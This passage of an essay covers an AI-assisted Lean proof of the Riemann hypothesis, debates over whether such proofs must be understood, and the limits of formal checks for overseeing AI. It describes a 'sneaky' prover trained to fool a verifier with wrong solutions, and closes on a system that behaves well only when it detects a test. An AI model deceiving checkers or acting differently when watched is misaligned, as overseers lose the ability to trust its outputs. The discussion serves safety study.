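On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Deleting unused code could not have achieved this. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that an outside project had tried it and could remove only about 8 per cent. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for simplifications throughout, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments.

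The shorter version has no unproved steps of its own and depends on the same three standard axioms as the original. Rubinstein found that its five theorems are worded the same as the original ones and that six checkers accept them. But it uses a different version of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the same words could in principle mean something slightly different. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland compared the two versions and found some differences in the lower-level definitions, but did not formally check that the versions are equivalent. The original and the shorter version both use Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which is worded the same in each.

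The count of 76,000 lines also leaves out Mathlib. Jay describes the original proof as seven times the size of Mathlib, which would make Mathlib about 2.5 million lines long. The 76,000-line version is therefore short only for a reader who already has Mathlib, just as a description of a concept is shorter for a reader who knows the words in it.

Estimates of the proof's length in ordinary prose vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

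| Pages | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| More than 250,000 | Written versions of the original proof, which Alpöge chose not to publish |
| Under 1,300 | Jay's estimate for the 76,000-line version |
| 265 | Rubinstein's guide to the original proof |
| 73 | An account by Jimmie Adriazola, written with Claude |

Jay's figure assumes that a line of the compact code would need as much prose as a line of the original. This is doubtful because Claude wrote the compact version to use as few lines as possible. The two shortest documents are not complete proofs. Rubinstein's guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright, and Adriazola's account lists the steps it assumes without proof. No one yet knows how long a complete, readable proof would have to be.

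The original length was therefore a poor guide to whether people could understand the argument. Anthropic has also produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long, but mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published one in about 130 pages for readers who already knew the background. If new attempts to shorten the Riemann proof fail, that would not show that no shorter proof exists, for much the same reason that Chaitin's theorem makes it hard to rule out short explanations.

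### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. On this view, the Lean files settle the question but don't serve the purpose of a proof. The main reason they give is that mathematicians can go through a proof themselves and so believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word.

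Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers on the Lean files without having to trust Anthropic, though they must rely on software instead of their own understanding of the argument. Ordinary proofs also involve a good deal of trust. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on tools from areas they don't know well, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

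Other mathematicians see understanding as a later stage of the work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) includes checking, explaining and publishing a proof among the steps that follow finding it. The last step, which he considers the most valuable part of the process, is *canonicalization*, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett quotes him as calling for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on *digesting* proofs. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises Tao's view that AI is already strong at producing proofs and improving fast at checking them, while the later stages still need sustained human work.

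When Alpöge released his proof, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced that day. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) takes the similar position that the purpose of mathematics is to discover significant truths and how they connect. Mathematicians use proof to confirm such discoveries.

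The two sides disagree less than the word "empty" suggests, since nobody claims that the Lean files explain why the hypothesis is true. Buzzard, whose questions the certification answered, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". So they disagree partly about what to call a proof, and partly about whether and how soon people will come to understand this one. Evidence can settle only the second question.

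*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a map of the argument by Bartosz Naskręcki, appeared online the day after the release. It divides the proof into one difficult estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. Checkers have confirmed those two steps separately, assuming the estimate. People can therefore already follow the outline and know where the difficulty lies, but Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

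The concepts in the proof may also be familiar. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof seems so far to rely only on existing kinds of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of its links joined steps in different fields. The sorting was automatic and rough. If it is broadly right, mathematicians as a group may already have most of the concepts in the proof, although no single mathematician has them all. Understanding the proof would then mean combining known concepts, as with exclusive-or, and experts could learn the ones they lack from one another.

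Many people want such lessons. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' move 37 moment. In both cases, people were soon convinced of a result without learning the concept behind it. The test of whether they have learned it since is also the same in both cases: whether they can apply the method to a new problem without the machine. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, assuming three published theorems. But AI did much of the searching and drafting in all the follow-up work, so this does not show that a person could have made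 the extension alone.

### Training for readable solutions

If checkers reward only correctness, nothing encourages AI systems to produce readable work. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a Lean proof of 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as an informal solution.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models directly for readability, using school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. So they trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct, then rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. After several rounds, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but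 worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training can also produce more convincing mistakes.

The experiment measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, but not whether they could solve a similar problem afterwards, which acquiring the concept would require.

Later systems learn to shorten Lean proofs, with the checker confirming that each shorter version is still valid. This removes the risk of a convincing mistake, but a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Sernau's team released a second edition for human readers, with a guide and more documentation. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. According to McBurnett, Tao calls AI's record on explaining proofs "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones.

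A readable explanation also needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, which came in both prose and Lean. They found that the two versions do not correspond, so Lean's acceptance of its version gives no assurance that the prose version is correct. They also proved that guaranteeing a faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it in every case. Similarly, even if every line of the Lean proof of Riemann is right, a guide that an AI model helped to write could misdescribe it, and only a reader who understands both could tell.

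### Questions without a formal check

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually good candidate for checking because mathematicians already agree on its exact meaning. Most questions that people ask about an AI system, such as "Is this plan safe?" or "Is this what we would want if we understood the consequences?", have no agreed formal statement. A proof checker can't help with such a question until somebody has turned it into precise conditions.

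Developers can often specify part of what makes a program safe. For example, they can state precisely that a program never deletes a file outside its own folder, and a computer may be able to check a proof of this. But a program that meets this condition could still send the files to a stranger. Each added condition rules out one more kind of harm, but the list covers only harms that somebody thought of. Deciding whether the list is long enough requires some understanding of what the program might do, which the overseer may lack.

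Checking a system's reasons is even harder. Suppose a medical system recommends a treatment and explains its choice. Trials can show whether patients recover more often, just as repeated games can show whether a move helps to win, but they can't show that the explanation is the system's real reason. There is also no agreed definition of "real reason" that a formal check could use.

Statistical checks can also fail when the system can recognise them. PAC verification assumes that the examples come from the same source as the cases the rule will later be applied to. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test breaks that assumption, and no number of test questions will reveal its bad behaviour if it recognises every one as a test.
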